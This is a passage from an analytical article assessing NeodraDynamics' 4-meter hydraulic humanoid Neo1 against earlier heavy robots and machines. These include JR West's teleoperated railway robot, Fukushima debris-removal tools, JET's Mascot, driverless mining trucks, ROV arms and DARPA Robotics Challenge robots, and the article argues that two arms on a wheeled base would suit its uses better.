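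Development of JR West's railway maintenance robot began in 2020, according to *JR西日本、鉄道設備メンテナンスに多機能人型ロボットを使用開始* (kawai, 2024). The partners were a maintenance company in the JR West group, the robotics company Jinki Ittai, and the railway equipment maker Nippon Signal. In *多機能鉄道重機を開発しています*, JR West (2022) announced that prototype trials would start in April 2022 and that it aimed to put the machine to work in spring 2024. JR West missed that date by a few months. DRONE.jp reports that Nippon Signal turned the prototype into a product under license from Jinki Ittai, and that the maintenance company operates it.

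Jinki Ittai's president, Kanaoka, was dismayed that hardly any robots were active in the areas hit by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, even though researchers had spent years on disaster robots. Kanaoka concluded that rescuers would use robots in a disaster only if the robots were already everyday equipment, and in 2015 turned the company toward routine infrastructure and construction work (Government of Japan, 2026). NeodraDynamics has included disaster work in its plans from the start.

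The robot can hold up to 40 kg and work at heights of up to 12 meters, nearly all of which comes from the boom. Neo1 is four meters tall and could reach perhaps 5 meters from the ground with its arms raised, so it would be too short for much of this work. The railway robot's own size is less certain. heise online's *Japan* gives a height of about 6 meters without the truck and an arm span of about 12.2 meters, but the 12.2-meter figure is almost certainly the working height, and the 6-meter figure may also be a mistake.

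#### How the operator feels the load

According to AFP's *Japan deploys humanoid robot for railway maintenance* (2024), the operator sees through cameras in the robot's head. The controls also push back against the operator. In slides from 2024, Kanaoka explains this method, called power-amplifying bilateral control ("bilateral" because signals go both ways).

When the operator pushes a control stick, the system measures the force, multiplies it and makes the robot's hand push with the multiplied force. The hand's movement depends on this force and on whatever the hand touches. The system scales that movement down and makes the stick follow it.

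If the force is multiplied by 20, a push of 20 newtons on the stick makes the robot's hand push with 400 newtons, just enough to hold 40 kg. If the movement is also divided by 5, the stick moves 2 cm when the hand moves 10 cm. When a branch stops the hand, the stick stops too, so the operator notices at once, which wouldn't happen with a stick that only set a position.

Kanaoka recommends a robot with high force and high backdrivability, meaning that an outside push can easily move its joints. Seal friction makes high backdrivability harder to achieve in a hydraulic robot, because a light touch may move neither the joint nor the stick.

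Neo1's payload would also require far more amplification. Holding 250 kg with one arm takes about 2,450 newtons, so an operator who pushes with 20 newtons would need that force amplified about 120 times. A hand tremor of 1 newton would then reach the load as about 120 newtons, the weight of a 12 kg object. Software can filter out a tremor, but filtering adds delay, and hydraulic joints are already slow to respond.

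#### What the machine has done since 2024

Viory's *Train terminators here!* (2024) shows the robot cutting back trees in Kyoto that November with a circular saw and a chainsaw. A speaker in the film says the robot can grab a large tree while cutting it, which keeps the tree from falling on the machine and knocking it over. This is a good reason for the robot to have two arms, whether or not it looks human.

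East Japan Railway (JR East), a separate company, introduced the machine in March 2026. JR East and JR West's announcement, *共創で進化する鉄道電気分野の「設備のスマートメンテナンス」や「工事業務の機械化・DX」* (2026), says they are also developing tools for it together. A second user is better evidence than the first, since JR East had no prototype of its own to justify. However, the two railways had agreed in February 2025 to share technology, so this was not an ordinary open-market sale.

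That October, JR East showed the robot cutting branches near Nobeyama Station in the mountains of Nagano, with a claw for a left hand and a chainsaw for a right. Baseel (2026), in *Chainsaw robots helping keep trains running safely in east Japan [Video]* notes that the robot still needs an operator, so it has to follow the maintenance crews' shifts. Crews traditionally work at night between the last train and the first, but more and more workers are asking for day shifts, and working by day means closing the line to passengers. According to a second-hand report on InternetUA, JR East plans to make the robot autonomous later, with AI that picks out the obstacles to remove.

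The most instructive part of the story for Neo1 is that JR West, after two years of experience with its humanoid, made the next one smaller and chose a machine with a simpler shape for heavy lifting. railf.jp's *JR西日本，新たな多機能鉄道重機2機種を営業線へ導入* (2026) reports that the new humanoid is smaller and lighter, has a longer boom and will cut trees, with use due to start in November 2026. The robot for heavier loads has a single arm and stands on the deck of a lift beside human workers. It can hold 120 kg, three times as much as the original humanoid.

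The robots' labor savings are less clear than the coverage suggests. In 2022, JR West aimed for about 30% fewer workers per job, which would cut a crew of ten to seven and matter a great deal to a railway short of staff. The launch announcement in June 2024 listed the same 30% as an effect, before regular work had begun, and in October 2026 it was an aim again. The figure therefore looks like a planning target rather than a result measured on the line.

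#### Heavier loads and electric drives

Jinki Ittai is also developing a robot for loads in Neo1's class. To strengthen expressway bridges against earthquakes, builders use cranes or chains to hoist steel brackets that can weigh a tonne or more, and workers bolt them on high above the ground. The Government of Japan describes a prototype that would do this by remote control, position the brackets to within a millimeter and cut installation time by more than 75%. These are all goals, and the company planned its first tests on a real site for 2026. None of Neo1's published uses is as specific as installing these brackets.

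The company has also tried to replace hydraulics. Fukushima Prefecture's *浜通りの未来を拓く実用化開発プロジェクト* (2020) describes a project that ran from 2019 to 2021 to develop an electric actuator as powerful and shock-resistant as a hydraulic one. After finishing the actuator, the engineers planned to replace the hydraulic cylinders of an existing machine with it, and then to use it in a new type of heavy machine. Kanaoka's slides include a fully electric excavator prototype. NeodraDynamics therefore can't assume that hydraulics will remain the only option for strong robots, although this work doesn't prove that electric drives can match hydraulics at 250 kg per arm.

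### Giant robots with a pilot inside

The robots closest to Neo1 in height were built to carry a pilot and to entertain. The artist Kogoro Kurata and the roboticist Wataru Yoshizaki presented Kuratas in Japan in 2012. It is about 4 meters tall and has hydraulic joints, a diesel engine and four legs that end in wheels. Its best-known appearance was a staged fight in 2017 against the robots of MegaBots, an American company that later closed and auctioned its own robot online.

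Kuratas weighs about 4.5 tonnes, nearly four times as much as Neo1, though the two are roughly the same height. Part of the difference comes from its cockpit, its wheeled legs and a structure that wasn't designed to save weight. Kuratas also carries its own engine, while Neo1 got its power through a cable. This is another reason to ask what NeodraDynamics included in its 1.2-tonne figure.

Method-2, from the South Korean company Hankook Mirae Technology, is the closest match to Neo1 in size and shape. It is about 4 meters tall, weighs about 1.5 tonnes and stands on two legs, and its arms copy the movements of the pilot's arms. In late 2016 the company showed it taking slow steps indoors, on a power cable, and talked about sending it into places too dangerous for unprotected people. No such work appears to have followed. Almost ten years later, Neo1 was also on a cable and its walking was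 unfinished, so walking at this size is evidently still difficult.

In 2023, the Japanese company Tsubame Industries presented Archax, a 4.5-meter, 3.5-tonne robot that rolls on four wheels. Tsubame aimed it at wealthy enthusiasts, priced it at about 400 million yen (then a little under $3 million), and hoped the technology might later help in disasters. Buyers who want an exciting ride don't need a robot that works eight hours a day, so a sale would not show that Archax could do industrial work.

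### What separated the railway robot from the rest

The sizes and payloads in the table are makers' figures.

| Machine | Size | Payload | Control | Work outside demonstrations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic Atlas | 1.5 m, 89 kg | No comparable figure | Software and operators | Research and a contest | Retired in 2024 for an electric design |
| Guardian GT | 2.1 m arms on tracks or wheels | 454 kg | Teleoperation | None known | Maker moved to lighter robots, then software |
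| Guardian XT | Under 1.83 m, under 113 kg | 45 kg per arm | Teleoperation | No steady work known | Maker moved to software |
| JR West's first humanoid | Works up to 12 m high | 40 kg | Teleoperation with force feedback | Painting and tree cutting since 2024 | In use at two railways, newer model announced |
| Kuratas | 4 m, 4.5 tonnes | No comparable figure | Pilot inside | Staged fight | Show machine |
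| Method-2 | 4 m, 1.5 tonnes | No comparable figure | Pilot inside | None known | Did not reach industrial work |
| Archax | 4.5 m, 3.5 tonnes | No comparable figure | Pilot inside | None known | Offered to enthusiasts |
| Neo1 | 4 m, 1.2 tonnes | 500 kg | Scripted motion | None | Prototype |

Human control and a stable base were probably necessary for the railway robot's success, but they can't fully explain it, because the Guardian GT had both. Strength doesn't explain it either, since the GT could lift 11 times as much. Human control and a stable base allowed JR West to start work without first solving balance or autonomy, and NeodraDynamics has solved neither.

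The clearest difference is that the railway robot's developers knew what job it would do before they finished designing it. A company that maintains railway lines helped develop it, knew which trees and steel supports it would have to reach, and would save money if it worked. The work comes back every year as trees grow and paint wears off. It also doesn't require much precision, since a branch cut 2 cm too long does no harm. Sarcos, by contrast, offered its robots to construction, defense, logistics and utility companies, whose jobs have little in common.

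On this point Neo1 looks more like the Guardian robots. JD Industrial is supposed to help find uses for it, so the search for uses began after the robot was built. NeodraDynamics could still choose one task with one customer, put the arms on a wheeled base and let a person steer.

These cases are too few to establish a reliable rule. One of the seven earlier machines in the table reached regular paid work. Even if the seven were a random sample of such robots, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from less than 1% to about 58%. The cases are also not independent, because the two Guardian robots came from the same company and their outcomes were tied to what happened to it.

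The sample also isn't random. Robots get into a comparison like this because they look human or appeared in a good video, so projects that failed without publicity are missing. The table also leaves out successes, because most hydraulic machines that do heavy lifting commercially are excavators, cranes and loaders, which don't look human.

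## How machines already do dangerous work, and whether a human shape helps

Machines already do much of the work that NeodraDynamics proposes for Neo1, and very few of them look like people. Cranes lift nuclear fuel, driverless trucks haul ore, and hydraulic arms on underwater vehicles turn valves on the seabed. Many of these machines have two arms, one to hold and one to cut or turn, but legs and five-fingered hands are rare.

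### Nuclear fuel and debris

According to InternetUA, NeodraDynamics wants its modules to handle nuclear fuel. The fuel comes in bundles of long metal rods called assemblies. An assembly for a boiling-water reactor weighs about 300 kg. One for a large pressurized-water reactor, the more common type, is about as long as Neo1 is tall and weighs 600 to 700 kg, which is more than the robot's claimed payload. Plants move both kinds with a crane that keeps them under several meters of water, which cools the fuel and blocks its radiation.

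Cranes still move nuclear fuel after an accident. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted down in March 2011. Between April 2019 and February 2021, the plant's owner, TEPCO, removed all 566 fuel assemblies from the Unit 3 storage pool with a remotely controlled machine that spanned the pool. A hoist lifted the fuel, and two manipulators helped clear the rubble around it.

The melted fuel is much harder to remove. Units 1 to 3 hold an estimated 880 tonnes of debris, a mixture of fuel, metal and concrete. In Unit 2, TEPCO reaches it through an opening about 55 cm across, using a gripper on a telescopic rod that extends to about 22 meters. The device brought out about 0.7 grams in November 2024 and about 0.2 grams in April 2025, together roughly a billionth of the total.

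TEPCO also has a jointed robot arm about 22 meters long, but problems in testing repeatedly delayed it. As of late 2025, the company planned to use it in fiscal 2026. It expects full-scale removal to start in fiscal 2037 at the earliest.

So far, machines have had to fit through a small hole, reach a long way and keep working in the radiation, and strength has not been the bottleneck. In 2024, TEPCO explored Unit 1 with drones that weighed 185 grams each. Neo1's chest would not fit through the opening in Unit 2. Full-scale removal will need stronger equipment, but its designers will also have to cut a larger opening, so they can design the two to fit each other.

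### What radiation does to a machine

A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation equal to one joule of energy per kilogram of material. In 2018, TEPCO measured 7 to 8 grays an hour beneath the reactor of Unit 2 and more than 40 at another point inside the containment. The table shows roughly how long different things would last at 8 grays an hour. The limits are order-of-magnitude estimates because they depend on the exact material, the temperature and the presence of oxygen.

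| What absorbs the radiation | Dose that does serious damage | Time at 8 grays an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 4 to 5 grays, fatal to about half of people without treatment | About half an hour |
| Ordinary electronics | About 100 grays | Half a day |
| PTFE, used in bearings and seals | About 1,000 grays | 5 days |
| Nitrile rubber, a common seal material | About 100,000 grays | 17 months |
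| Mineral hydraulic oil | About 1,000,000 grays | 14 years |

Radiation makes ordinary electronics fail long before rubber seals or oil do. In September 2024, both cameras at the tip of TEPCO's telescopic device stopped sending pictures. The company suspected that radiation had built up an electric charge in them. Work resumed in late October, after technicians replaced the cameras.

The hydraulic modules that NeodraDynamics claims are radiation-resistant are therefore among the easiest parts of a robot to protect, though the choice of seals matters. Kawasaki's engineers used PTFE to solve a friction problem, but it would be one of the first materials to crumble in a reactor building.

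Hydraulics has one advantage here. The pump, the valves and most of the electronics can stay behind a thick wall, with only hoses running to the arm. The arm responds more slowly, though, because long hoses stretch and the oil in them compresses. A free-walking robot would lose this advantage because it carries its valves and computer into the radiation.

A hydraulic oil leak is worse in a nuclear plant than in a factory, because the spilled oil becomes radioactive waste. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland therefore developed a manipulator driven by pressurized water for maintaining ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. A water leak is less troublesome, but water lubricates poorly and causes corrosion, so engineers can't simply use it in a machine designed for oil.

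### Remote maintenance at JET

The operators of the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment near Oxford that ran from 1983 to 2023, have some of the longest experience of using a two-armed machine in a place people should not enter. JET's walls became radioactive in use, so the operators maintained it with Mascot, a pair of electric arms on the end of a jointed boom that reached in through a port in the side of the vessel.

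The operator held a second pair of arms in a room outside. Mascot copied the movements of these arms, and motors in them let the operator feel what Mascot touched. In 1998, JET's staff used the system to replace the divertor, the part at the bottom of the vessel that takes the most heat, without sending anyone inside. Between 2009 and 2011, they used it to replace thousands of wall tiles.

Mascot resembles the upper half of a person because an operator with two arms can easily control two similar ones. But each of its arms handles only about 10 to 20 kg, far less than the 250 kg NeodraDynamics claims. JET's engineers designed the tiles and bolts so that Mascot could grip them with simple jaws and special tools. A plant designed for remote maintenance in this way can do without human-like hands.

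NeodraDynamics might do better dismantling old plants, because nobody designed them for robots. The usual machine for rough demolition there is a remote-controlled model such as the Brokk 170, whose arm researchers have controlled with a policy trained in simulation. The Brokk weighs about 1.6 tonnes, not much more than Neo1, and like Neo1 it has hydraulic joints and runs on a power cable. But it is under 80 cm wide, so it can drive through an ordinary door, and it extends four supports before it starts work.

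### Mining

Mines have automated the largest loads first. Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in Australia in 2008. By 2025, Komatsu and Caterpillar each had more than 600 driverless trucks working for customers worldwide. Many of these trucks carry over 200 tonnes, at least 400 times Neo1's claimed payload. In May 2025, the Chinese state-owned power company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks into service at a single open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia.

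Zoomlion, a Chinese equipment maker, says its driverless mining trucks have electric and mechanical braking, plus a retarder that slows the truck without wearing out the brake pads. The company says the trucks are in use at scale but gives no number. With three ways of braking, a truck can nearly always stop, and once it stops it is safe, unlike a balancing robot.

Underground miners use loaders, which are low vehicles with a bucket at the front. The largest carry more than 20 tonnes. After blasting, the roof over the broken rock may be unsupported, so an operator drives the loader in by remote control, sometimes from an office on the surface. Many loaders can drive themselves between the rock pile and the dumping point, which lets one person look after several.

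Smaller robots do some of the inspection. IT之家 describes a robot dog from the Beijing conference that carries a laser scanner, an infrared camera and gas sensors into tunnels and dangerous cavities that people can hardly reach. It only takes measurements, so it needs almost no strength and benefits from being small. Neo1 could not stand upright in a tunnel less than 4 meters high, and tunnels in narrow ore veins are often lower than that.

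Coal mines pose another difficulty, because methane can explode when it makes up about 5 to 15% of the air. Neo1's hydraulic cylinders are an advantage because they make no sparks, but its pump motor, cameras, computer and electric forearms would still need heavy flameproof housings. Mines also often require hydraulic fluids that don't burn easily, so the company might have to replace the oil and some of the seals.

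People in mines still do many awkward jobs by hand, such as packing explosives into drill holes or changing conveyor belt rollers. Two dexterous arms would help with both. But explosives come in light cartridges or through a hose, and a roller usually weighs tens of kilograms, so neither job needs a half-tonne payload.

### Ports and heavy assembly

Container cranes lift 30 tonnes or more, and driverless vehicles have moved containers in Rotterdam since 1993. Even an empty 20-foot container weighs over 2 tonnes, more than four times what Neo1 is supposed to lift. A more plausible job for Neo1 is handling twist-locks, the steel fasteners that join stacked containers. Dockworkers still fit and remove most of them by hand, close to moving loads. A twist-lock weighs only about 6 kg, so this is another dangerous job that requires more dexterity than strength.

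Heavy assembly suits the 500 kg figure better. Factories usually hang heavy parts from an overhead crane or a balancing arm, which carries the weight while a worker guides the part into place. The worker's hands are close to the suspended part, and crushed fingers are a familiar injury. A robot that could carry and align the part would remove that risk. It would have to align the part about as well as a worker does by feel, but the published coverage shows no test of this.

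### Under water

The hydraulic arms on remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), which offshore companies use on the seabed, are the best match for Neo1's arms. ROVs get power and commands through a cable from a ship. The larger ones weigh several tonnes and usually have two arms. One is a simple, strong grabber that holds on to the structure, and the other does the delicate work.

The TITAN 4 from Schilling Robotics is a common choice for the delicate work. The arm weighs about 100 kg in air, reaches 1.92 meters, and works at depths of up to 4,000 meters in its standard version. Its maker says it can lift up to 454 kg, but only 122 kg at full reach.

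These figures help to judge NeodraDynamics' claim. At full reach, the load puts this torque on the TITAN 4's shoulder:

122 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1.92 m ≈ 2,300 N·m

To hold the 500 kg claimed for Neo1 at a distance of 1 meter, each of its two arms would need about 2,450 N·m of torque. If the shoulder sets the limit, a pair of TITAN 4 arms could hold about 470 kg at that distance, so Neo1 would need arms only slightly stronger than ones customers can already buy. This comparison doesn't cover legs, because an ROV floats, with foam on top to offset its weight.

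Legs would be a handicap on much of the seabed. Assume that Neo1's parts take up 0.3 cubic meters. The water then bears about 300 kg of its weight, leaving 900 kg on the ground. If it walks on feet measuring 60 by 30 cm, the foot on the ground presses down with:

900 kg × 9.81 m/s² ÷ 0.18 m² ≈ 49,000 Pa

Very soft mud with a shear strength of 3,000 Pa supports a pressure of only about 15,000 to 18,000 Pa at its surface, so the robot would sink until it reached firmer mud. An ROV avoids this by hovering.

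### Disaster sites

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which several teams used hydraulic Atlas robots, was the strongest test of the idea that disaster robots should be shaped like people. DARPA launched the contest with Fukushima in mind, reasoning that a robot that could use doors, stairs, vehicles and tools made for people could go wherever a plant worker could.

In the finals, in California in June 2015, 23 teams had an hour each to complete eight tasks. Each robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs. Operators controlled the robots remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately interrupted for up to half a minute at a time.

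Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. It had legs with wheels at the knees and feet, so it could kneel and roll on flat floors. The third-placed robot, CHIMP from Carnegie Mellon University, had tracks on all four limbs. An Atlas, which walked on two legs, came second but fell in both of its runs, as many of the walking robots did. The results favored human-like reach and hands on a body that did not have to balance all the time.

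Humanoid robots have improved greatly since then and would fall much less often today, but Neo1's size would still be a problem. The driving, door and stair tasks all assumed a robot about as big as a person. A 4-meter robot could not have sat in the vehicle or passed through the door.

Since 2015, rescuers have mostly used machines without a human shape. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, a Japanese contractor stabilized a huge landslide with remote-controlled excavators and other construction machines, because further slides could have buried operators on site. When Notre-Dame burned in April 2019, firefighters sent in Colossus, a tracked robot weighing about 500 kg, to spray water inside the cathedral as the roof collapsed. Drones now often survey a site before anyone enters. Each of these machines does one part of a rescue worker's job, which is much easier than doing the whole job.

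Robot makers continue to propose human-like machines for dangerous work. Satyress's Threehalves, from 2026, is operated remotely. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) describes Unitree's GD01, a half-ton machine about 2.7 meters tall that can walk on two or four legs and punch through walls. Four legs would make a tall robot much harder to tip over. But the GD01 carries its pilot in its chest, so using it in a fire or a reactor would still put a person in danger, and Unitree's founder says the idea grew out of robot boxing.

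### The objection to a four-meter body

The usual argument for humanoid robots is that they can work in places built for people. Łysoń points out that Neo1 lacks this advantage because doors, stairs, corridors and assembly stations are sized for people, and a robot more than twice as tall can't use most of them. He asks why anyone would choose it over an excavator or a manipulator on tracks, since such machines have done heavy work for decades without having to balance.

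The numbers support the first objection. An ordinary door is about 2 meters high and 90 cm wide. If Neo1 has human proportions, its shoulders are more than a meter across, so it could not fit through even by crouching. Its fingers would be more than twice as thick as a person's and would not fit the trigger of a normal drill.

Floors are a less obvious obstacle, because a walking robot puts its whole weight on one foot at each step. Carrying a 500 kg load, Neo1 would have a total mass of 1,700 kg and press down on that foot with about 16.7 kilonewtons. ASCE 7, the usual American standard for building loads, requires floors for heavy manufacturing to bear a concentrated load of at least 13.3 kilonewtons, and office floors at least 8.9. Many factory floors are stronger than the minimum, particularly those that lie directly on the ground, but an engineer would have to check every upper floor,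 walkway and drain cover on the route.

A mini-excavator of about Neo1's weight typically lifts a few hundred kilograms, and less with its arm stretched out, so on paper Neo1 is strong for its weight. But the excavator often costs less than $30,000, and it can dig, break concrete or grip logs with different attachments. Anyone who needs more lift can buy a bigger one, since extra weight rarely matters on open ground.

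### The company's reply

NeodraDynamics defends its "super-humanoid" with the principle in the title of its December 1 statement, *Embodied AI Robots Should Exceed Human Capability, Not Replicate It*. Edwards quotes Yang Tao as saying that robots should "surpass human physical limits" instead of merely copying human forms.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about doors and stairs, because Neo1 doesn't have to fit at a person's workstation if it isn't meant to replace the person there. Łysoń himself has some sympathy with the idea, and asks why a robot should be limited to what a human body can do.

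The principle does not answer the question about excavators, which have exceeded human strength for more than a century. It supports building strong machines but gives no reason to build one with a head, two legs and five fingers on each hand. If anything, it is an argument against those features, because a designer who doesn't have to copy people can choose the number of arms and the kind of base that suit the job.

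The Chinese appliance maker Midea has built a factory robot, MIRO U, that it also calls a "super humanoid". According to ForkLog's *China Unveils Futuristic Six-Armed and Four-Legged Robots*, it has six arms, moves on wheels and can turn on the spot. eWeek's *China Debuts Six-Armed ‘Super Humanoid’ Robot* explains that it keeps a human-like head and torso because these help at workstations of human height. Midea planned to use it in a washing-machine plant in Wuxi and expected it to raise efficiency there by 30%. Neo1 keeps more of the human form than MIRO U does, although it has less need for it.

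Being stronger than people also does not make a robot better at useful work. The founder of UBTech, which makes humanoids, estimated that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. MERICS also notes that they lack dexterity. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, against 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed machines for a single purpose. The gap partly reflects how new humanoids are, but it also shows that factories with a definite task usually buy single-purpose machines.

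A human shape can also mislead buyers. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* reports Brooks's warning that people judge a robot's abilities and intelligence by its looks. Nobody expects an excavator to thread a nut, but a visitor who sees a robot with five fingers may well assume that it can, even if it has only ever opened its hand in a scripted sequence.

### The case for two arms

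The better argument for Neo1 comes from other people's machines, most clearly those used for cutting. An excavator with one arm can cut a steel beam, but then the beam falls. With a second arm, the operator can hold the piece and put it down where it belongs. JR West's railway robot holds branches for the same reason.

Hitachi built two-armed hydraulic machines for demolition and disaster work. From 2013, operators at Fukushima Daiichi used one of them, ASTACO-SoRa, by remote control to clear rubble inside the Unit 3 reactor building. It did this work on tracks, without legs or fingers, and each arm could lift about 150 kg. Of the machines used at the plant, it was perhaps the closest to what NeodraDynamics proposes for nuclear sites.

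A second arm can also counter reaction forces. When a robot turns a stiff valve with a torque of 500 N·m, the valve twists the robot back just as hard. If the other hand grips the pipe half a meter away, a push of 1,000 newtons there cancels the twist, and almost none of it reaches the base. A floating ROV needs this because it has no ground to brace against. It could also keep a tall robot on a narrow base from falling over while turning the valve.

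Two arms also suit the operator. Mascot and the Guardian GT both let a person use the reflexes of their own shoulders and elbows, whereas an excavator driver has to learn which lever moves which joint. This advantage applies only while a person is steering, so an autonomous robot would not need two arms for this reason.

Customers have been slow to accept the argument for two arms. Hitachi showed its first two-armed machine in the mid-2000s, and two decades later nearly all excavators still have one arm. A second arm adds cost, weight and hoses, and most digging and loading doesn't need it. The market for two strong arms is probably limited to dismantling, rescue and installation work where a part must not fall or swing. That may be enough for a small company, but it is much narrower than the list of uses NeodraDynamics has published.

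### Whether the hands need fingers

The case for five-fingered hands is weaker. Most heavy manipulators have a gripper with two or three jaws, and industry has adapted objects to suit it. Offshore equipment, for example, often has T-shaped handles that an ROV can grasp easily and standard sockets for its turning tools. A gripper has few moving parts, is easy to seal, and can apply its whole force to one object.

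Fingers are more useful where nobody has prepared the objects, as in a collapsed building, because they can close around an odd shape and spread the pressure. *Design and Control of an Innovative Hydraulic Underactuated Hand* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a hydraulic hand for rescue and medical uses that weighs 0.72 kg and holds 16 kg, 22 times its own weight. The hand is underactuated, meaning it has fewer actuators than joints, so its fingers adapt to an object's shape without separate control of every joint.

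If that hand were scaled up for a 4-meter robot in the same way as the Ritsumeikan arm, it could hold about 85 kg, about a third of the 250 kg that each of Neo1's hands would have to bear. Neo1's designers may have found room for wider pistons, or may expect the robot to cradle heavy loads on its palms and forearms. A simple hook or clamp would be safer for the heaviest loads, leaving the fingers for lighter objects. A quick coupling at the wrist, like the one on an excavator's arm, would let the robot switch between them.

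### What remains if the arms go on wheels

NeodraDynamics is reportedly considering a wheeled base, and almost all the arguments for two arms would still apply. The arms could still hold and cut, cancel reaction forces and follow an operator's movements. A wide base would carry the pump and a battery low, where their weight would help keep the robot upright.

With the change, Neo1 would lose some access to stairs and rubble, but less than a human-sized robot would, since a 4-meter robot doesn't fit on most stairs anyway. On rubble, tracks or wheeled legs like those of ETH Zurich's walking excavator would have more points of contact with the ground than two feet.

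Designers in China are already combining legs and wheels. The Centaur robot, from a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, has two arms for heavy work on a base with both legs and wheels, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *From firefighting to patrol* (2025). Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology built a hydraulic robot whose wheels turn into feet. *Design and Experiment of Hydraulic Driven Deformable Wheeled Biped Robot* explains that they did this because a robot balancing on two wheels is inherently unstable, which often makes it worse at handling things. Replacing Neo1's two feet with two wheels would therefore help little, since it needs at least three well-spaced points of support.

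With wheels, Neo1 would no longer need to be 4 meters tall. A humanoid's height depends on its legs, but a wheeled machine can carry its arms on a mast or boom that folds down for doors and tunnels and rises for overhead work. Neo1 would then be a two-armed hydraulic manipulator, and buyers would compare it with the Brokk and the arms on an ROV on price, reach, hours between failures and how quickly an operator can finish a job.
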